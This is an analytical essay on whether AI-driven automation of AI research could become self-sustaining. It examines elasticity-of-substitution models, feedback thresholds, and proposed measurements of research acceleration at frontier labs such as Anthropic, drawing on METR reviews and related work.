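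### Experiments that must run in sequence

Research can also have a speed limit that doesn't depend on the amount of computing power. Suppose a team spends seven days planning and coding an experiment, waits three days for the result, and needs that result to plan the next one. Infinitely fast thinking would shorten the cycle from ten days to three, a speed-up of 3.3. The researchers interviewed for Forethought listed both computing power and the time experiments take to run as bottlenecks. Kokotajlo wants to think more about such limits, because the AI Futures Model assumes that computing power will be the constraint.

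Adding more chips would only partly help. A training run on ten times as many chips usually takes more than a tenth of the time, because the chips have to exchange data. And if the total number of chips is fixed, every chip added to one run has to come from another. Smaller runs and early stopping would help more.

Davidson sketches the idea with a formula in which weekly progress is the logarithm of 1,000 + √(LE), where L is labour and E is experiments. As written, the formula gives progress even with no research, but log(1 + √(LE)/1,000) has the shape he describes, with nearly proportional gains at first and rapidly diminishing ones later. A millionfold increase in labour multiplies √(LE) by 1,000. This makes progress 240 times faster if √(LE) is 10 today, 10 times faster if it is 1,000, and only 2.5 times faster if it is 100,000.

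Davidson rejects the formula partly because of this sensitivity. A sceptic has to choose the constant so that labour helps a great deal up to today's level and very little above it. Davidson also argues that the same formula would imply that other sciences should stop expanding research beyond some point, which has never happened. Both objections are fair, but they apply to the formula and not to the limit itself. The limit depends on how many results have to come one after another and how long each takes, and we can't infer either from the growth of labour and computing power since 2012.

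### What the formula still supplies

Even if we judged the ceiling perfectly, we still wouldn't know how fast research goes as it approaches that ceiling. The table below assumes a CES function with a ceiling of exactly 30 and varies only the share of today's research costs that goes to experiments.

| Experiments' share of costs today | ρ | 10 times the cognitive labour | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times |
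|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −0.35 | 4.0 | 18 | 29 |
| 50% | −0.20 | 2.8 | 10 | 23 |
| 70% | −0.10 | 1.9 | 5.0 | 12 |

Without the CES function, the range is much wider. If we assume only diminishing returns and equal cost shares, research could reach 30 times today's pace after a 59-fold increase in labour. If σ also never exceeds one, reaching that pace takes at least a 900-fold increase. Research could also remain near today's pace after a millionfold increase and approach the ceiling only after a far larger one.

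The procedure has one advantage for a forecaster who accepts the CES function. Large errors in the ceiling lead to much smaller errors in the speed-up at moderate input ratios. With equal cost shares, ceilings of 10 and 100 give speed-ups of 6.8 and 13 after a thousandfold increase. The gap widens at more extreme ratios, with speed-ups of 9.5 and 46 after a millionfold increase.

Still, the intuitions concern labs that nobody has seen, and they come mostly from people who already have a view on whether an explosion is likely. It would be better to ask about finite increases, as the interviewers did with their 900-fold example. A forecaster who wants to know how fast research would go with a thousand times more thinking can ask that directly, without guessing what happens at infinity and choosing a formula to work back from there. Asking the same people about 10, 100 and 1,000 times more labour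 would also show whether their answers fit a constant σ.

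## Can the elasticity be measured as the input mix changes?

AI companies are already changing the ratio of thinking to experiments, so they could measure how research responds to 10 or 100 times more thinking instead of asking people to imagine it. Cunningham and colleagues propose something similar. They doubt that anyone knows how researchers, AI systems and computing power combine to produce better algorithms, because nobody understands the returns to intelligence well. But forecasters can tell whether progress is self-reinforcing today from the current slope alone, meaning how much research speeds up when AI gets slightly better. Companies might be able to measure that slope without knowing the rest of the curve.

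One slope doesn't reveal σ, but two do. With the experimental input fixed, the percentage gain in output from 1 percent more cognitive labour equals cognitive labour's cost share, s. Rearranging the earlier equation for a changing cost share gives

ρ = (change in ln[s/(1−s)]) / (change in ln x)

where x is the input ratio and σ = 1/(1−ρ). The table shows the gain in output from 1 percent more cognitive labour at different ratios, if the gain is 0.5 percent today.

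| Rise in cognitive labour per experiment | σ = 0.7 | σ = 0.9 | σ = 1 | σ = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 0.43% | 0.48% | 0.50% | 0.54% |
| Tenfold | 0.27% | 0.44% | 0.50% | 0.63% |
| Hundredfold | 0.12% | 0.37% | 0.50% | 0.74% |
| Thousandfold | 0.05% | 0.32% | 0.50% | 0.83% |

A study would have to measure the slope to within a few hundredths of a percentage point to tell a σ of 0.7 from a σ of 1 after a doubling, but a very rough measurement would be enough after a hundredfold rise. A third measurement would also show whether σ was changing.

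### A threshold of 15 percent

Cunningham and colleagues treat AI progress as a loop. More efficient algorithms make models more capable, more capable models speed up research, and faster research makes algorithms more efficient. If hardware and human staff stay fixed, acceleration sustains itself as long as the product of the responses around the loop exceeds one:

(return to research) × (research effort gained per point of capability) × (points of capability gained from efficiency) > 1

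The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency and effort have both roughly tripled each year, so this factor is about one. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, measures capability. A 2.7-fold improvement in efficiency (one unit on a natural logarithmic scale) adds about 6.5 points to the index. For the product of the three factors to exceed one, the remaining factor has to exceed 1/6.5, so one more point must make research at least 15 percent more productive. One point is the difference between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

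Recent gains appear to be smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no measurable help. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff said AI makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 percent per point, compounded. Reaching the threshold would have required about a ninefold gain.

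The 9 percent is probably too high, because people tend to overrate the help they get from AI and because research also needs computing power. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt roughly models research progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. Under this formula, quadrupling labour with the same computing power speeds up research only 2.1-fold, or 5 percent per point.

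The threshold is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of algorithmic progress as high as tenfold a year. At that rate, the return to research would be 2.1 and the threshold would drop to about 7 percent, below the average gain of 9 percent a point. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates of software progress by a factor of nearly ten. An average over 16 points can also hide a recent rise. If AI doubled researchers' output over the first twelve points and again over the last four, the latest gain would be 19 percent a point. Cunningham and colleagues say the gain has been increasing and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

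Company accounts could provide a better estimate. If each point on the index is equivalent to having γ percent more AI workers of the old quality, then research effort rises by γ percent times the share of research spending that goes to running AI workers. Existing estimates put γ between about 15 and 30. AI workers would have to account for half of all research spending for the loop to sustain itself if γ is 30, and even 100 percent would barely be enough if it is 15. The estimates of γ are out of date, and although companies know their own spending shares, outsiders have almost no data on them.

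### Temporary growth spurts

Cunningham and colleagues allow the slopes to change. In one example, a model's overall efficiency, A, depends on the efficiencies of two algorithms, A₁ and A₂. The compute they use adds up, so 1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂, and AI can improve only the second algorithm. If both use the same amount of compute at first, a 1 percent improvement in the second raises overall efficiency by 0.5 percent. Once the second has improved tenfold, another 1 percent adds only 0.09 percent. By then overall efficiency has risen 1.8-fold, and it can never exceed twice its starting level.

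This is a CES function with a σ of one half, like the hypothetical laboratory's, except that the complements are two pieces of software. Such a bottleneck could stop an acceleration even with unlimited experiments. A spurt can also end because an algorithm is near its natural limit. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can be made at most twice as fast.

AI will probably help most with work whose results are easy to check, such as making models run faster, and less with designing new architectures. A company that measured the slope during a spurt would therefore get a high figure that was about to fall. Cunningham and colleagues account for this by adding to their condition a term for how quickly the slope is changing. To estimate that term, a company would need separate records for each part of its software.

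### Experiments on labour and computing power

When slopes are measured a year apart, better algorithms over that year can look exactly like substitution, an instance of the problem that Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez identified in 1978. A company can avoid the problem by giving different teams different mixes of inputs at the same time.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest three ways to measure the elasticity, from most to least expensive: assigning labour and computing power to teams at random, doing the same with AI labour in place of human labour, and asking managers what they could achieve with more of each. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill also call for assigning computing budgets at random, and for testing whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones. The table gives rough ranges and costs for a company with 100 equal research teams.

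| Method | Range of input ratios | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Random computing budgets | about 100-fold | most of the output of 16 teams for three months |
| AI agents in place of people | up to a millionfold, on small tasks | about $1 million for the largest group |
| Survey of managers | twofold, perhaps tenfold | a few hours of staff time |
| Tests at several scales | none directly | about a fifth of a frontier training run for each idea |

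A company can make thinking abundant relative to computing power without hiring anyone. If it cuts a team's computing power to 1 percent, the team has 100 times as much thinking per experiment as before. Measuring the elasticity of substitution (σ) takes far fewer teams when the cut is large. Suppose the output of similar teams varies by a factor of about 2.7 (one standard deviation), and the company knows that today's cost shares are equal. By the usual statistical standards, telling a σ of 0.7 from a σ of 1 would take about 24,000 teams in each group if the company halved computing budgets, 210 if it cut them tenfold, and 16 if it cut them a hundredfold.

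The 16 teams would produce only 4 to 10 percent of their usual output, a large sacrifice for a company racing its competitors. They could also borrow results from teams with normal budgets, which would make thinking look like a better substitute for experiments than it is. On the other hand, three months may be too short for people to develop methods that suit the new mix, which would make the measured σ too low. Davidson would regard a low σ from such an experiment as a short-run figure.

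With AI agents, a company could test the whole range of input ratios relevant to takeoff forecasts. It could vary the number of agents from 1 to 1,000 and the computing budget by the same factor, which gives a millionfold range of ratios. At an assumed $10 an hour for each agent, 1,000 agents working for 100 hours would cost $1 million. But such an experiment would only work for small, well-defined problems, and Cunningham and colleagues report that AI agents working alone on such problems often hit diminishing returns quickly. The result might be a poor guide to research on frontier models, where good ideas take longer to test.

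METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that could grow into an experiment of this kind. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, randomly assigned people either a newer or an older Claude model and had them spend eight hours making a training script run faster. Those with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The pilot measures how much a better model helps, but not how far it makes up for running fewer experiments. METR could measure that by randomising computing budgets as well.

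Surveys are inexpensive, but the version in the paper probably would not measure σ reliably. It asks managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with twice of both. Suppose doubling both would double progress and the two inputs matter equally. If a manager answers that twice the researchers would give 1.3 times the progress, σ is 0.4. An answer of 1.4 implies a σ of about 0.85, and 1.5 implies perfect substitutes. Rounding answers to the nearest tenth could therefore change the estimate greatly. Asking about ten times the researchers would distinguish these values better, but fewer managers have relevant experience.

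Staff may also misjudge their own productivity. In an early-2025 trial, software developers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had slowed them down by about the same amount. In a 2026 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and its framing. Greenblatt would prefer a survey of employees who fully understand the definitions. Working four times as fast, for example, is worth much more than having four times as many colleagues.

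Whitfill and Wu's two estimates differ because one treats raw computing power as the essential input and the other treats near-frontier experiments as essential. Tests at several scales would help to settle which is right. A company could take an idea from a tiny run and test it at each tenfold increase in size. If it stopped at a tenth of frontier scale and ran every test with and without the idea, the series would use about 22 percent of the computing power of a frontier run. Continuing to frontier scale would use about ten times as much. Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that very few organisations can afford tests at full scale.

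### What code output reveals

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as they had between 2021 and 2024. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to estimate what this means for research productivity, using a CES function whose inputs are coding and everything else a researcher does. If coding took up half of researchers' time before AI, and AI helps only with coding, then eight times as much code makes a researcher about 2.8 times as productive.

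The answer hardly depends on σ. It is 2.75 if σ is 0.5 and 2.91 if σ is 2. If σ is low, researchers would move time away from coding, so AI must have made each hour of coding much more productive to produce so much code. If σ is high, they would spend more time coding, so a smaller improvement per hour would be enough. The two effects nearly cancel out when code output has grown about 7.4-fold.

That is a coincidence, and it won't last as output grows. If contributors merged 50 times as much code, the same model would imply that researchers were 3.7 times as productive if σ is 0.5 and 13.5 times as productive if σ is 2. Code output would then be a poor guide to productivity unless σ was known from other evidence.

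The same data do constrain σ between coding and other work. If σ were 0.3, coding would now take up only 3.5 percent of researchers' time and AI would have made it 114 times faster. Kwa finds this implausible and concludes that σ is at least 0.5. A time-use survey could narrow the range considerably. In Kwa's model, σ is 0.5 if coding now takes up 17 percent of researchers' time, 0.7 if it takes up 32 percent, and 1 if it still takes up half. An eightfold change in output is large enough to make these cases easy to distinguish.

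But the σ that matters for a software intelligence explosion is the one that measures how far thinking can replace experiments. Even a perfect estimate of the σ in Kwa's model would not measure this, because coding and other research work are both forms of cognitive labour and the model leaves out computing power.

Lines of code are also a poor measure of research labour. AI systems tend to write longer code than people. If they write 1.83 times as much for the same function, which Kwa calls a "sketchy" estimate, the eightfold increase shrinks to 4.4-fold, and Kwa's more detailed model gives a gain of only about twofold. Researchers also produce code they would never have bothered to write by hand, such as tools to display a project's progress. Kwa still thinks coding agents make Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive, though some colleagues at METR put less weight on a single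 metric.

### Progress at twice the earlier pace

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed in November with a more direct measurement. METR spent eleven weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from other companies. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI, and is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training doesn't explain it.

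To estimate σ from the apparent natural experiment inside a leading company, where labour rose quickly and research sped up, forecasters would have to know how much labour rose. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, infers the rise in labour from the speed-up in research. Part of overall progress comes from larger training runs, so doubling the overall pace probably takes a 2.5- to 3-fold acceleration in algorithms. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3, assumes a Cobb-Douglas function with equal shares, and squares the figures to get a 4- to 9-fold increase in labour. This is a sensible way to estimate labour, but the result can't be evidence about σ because the method assumes that σ is one.

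The table works in the other direction. Each entry is the σ that would fit if algorithms improved 2.5 times as fast as before, cost shares were equal at the start, and the difficulty of finding new ideas had not risen faster than usual.

| Rise in effective research labour | σ if computing power for experiments stayed on trend | σ if it rose to twice its trend |
|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | infinite (perfect substitutes) | 0.31 |
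| 6.25-fold | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| 12-fold | 0.69 | 0.24 |
| 40-fold | 0.60 | 0.24 |

None of these labour figures is far-fetched. Anthropic's spring survey gave a fourfold gain, and Cotra reports that staff informally put the current gain at about 12-fold. In April, Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take about ten times the gain it was then seeing, or 40-fold if the survey figure is the right starting point. Greenblatt thought about fivefold would be enough. With Kwa's figure of 2.5-fold, no value of σ would fit unless something else had also sped up research.

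The second column matters even more. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy them more computing power for experiments. Allowing for this brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50 percent. METR's finding about training runs doesn't settle the point, because a company can expand its experiments without making its final runs grow faster. If labour and experiments grew at the same rate, their ratio didn't change, and the episode provides no information about σ. But Tadepalli infers the extra computing power from incentives, and actual figures for Anthropic's experiments would be much better evidence.

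METR may have seen such figures, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions include METR's analysis of bottlenecks. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That finding is mild evidence against a very low ceiling close to today's input mix, but outsiders can't check how METR reached it.

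Some of the acceleration may have had causes other than AI labour. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds faster progress on three of four metrics and links it to reasoning models, which improve about two to three times as fast as other models. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that the jump in capabilities with Anthropic's Mythos Preview may be temporary if it came from the model's unusual size. METR's internal data should help test both explanations, but their effects are hard to separate from those of AI labour using public data.

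### Measuring during a fast transition

The most serious objection to continual measurement is that the input mix may change faster than anyone can study it. Cunningham and colleagues cite an OpenAI report from July 2026 that the share of its research computing power going to internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If AI labour grew at that rate, it would increase tenfold during a three-month experiment and a millionfold in a year and a half. Reallocation alone can't sustain that rate, because a share can't exceed 100 percent. If the share were now 10 percent, reallocation could increase it only tenfold, and further growth would have to come from more hardware or more efficient AI.

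Publication also takes time. On November 5, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that models from mid-July, almost four months earlier, had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Measurement also gets harder as AI improves. According to Kwa, developers were so unwilling to work without AI that METR could no longer run a trial comparing work with and without it. The pilot with two Claude models avoids this problem, but it measures only the difference between one model and the next.

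Defenders of measurement can reply that measuring over a wider range leaves less to extrapolate. In the earlier calculation with a σ of 0.7, knowing the curve exactly up to a thousandfold rise, rather than a tenfold one, lowered the upper limit on output at a millionfold rise from 65,000 to 225. Forecasters can also look one step ahead at a time. If 1 percent more thinking now adds 0.5 percent to output, diminishing returns limit the speed-up from the next tenfold rise to 5.5-fold, or 3.2-fold if σ stays at or below one. If the gain has fallen to 0.27 percent by then, the following tenfold rise can multiply output by at most a further 3.4, or 1.9 if σ still stays at or below one. Forecasters would need to measure the slope again at each step, but they wouldn't need a formula for the whole curve.

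The usefulness of these measurements depends on how long each tenfold rise takes. If it takes five years, governments and companies have time to respond to each measurement. If it takes three months, they would get a good forecast for the next three months and little else. The limits also apply only to more thinking of the same kind. A model that can take over tasks no earlier model could do may suddenly raise the slope, so a low measurement today is only weak reassurance about the next generation.

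Publishing a few figures faster would help in either case. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how much of their research AI performs and how they allocate computing power, and includes a first set of figures from Anthropic. To estimate σ, outsiders would also need spending on researchers, AI workers and experiments over time, all of which are on Cunningham and colleagues' wish list. A company could publish those totals every quarter without revealing its algorithms. The totals would show whether the ratio of thinking to experiments was changing, but would not separate substitution from technical change.
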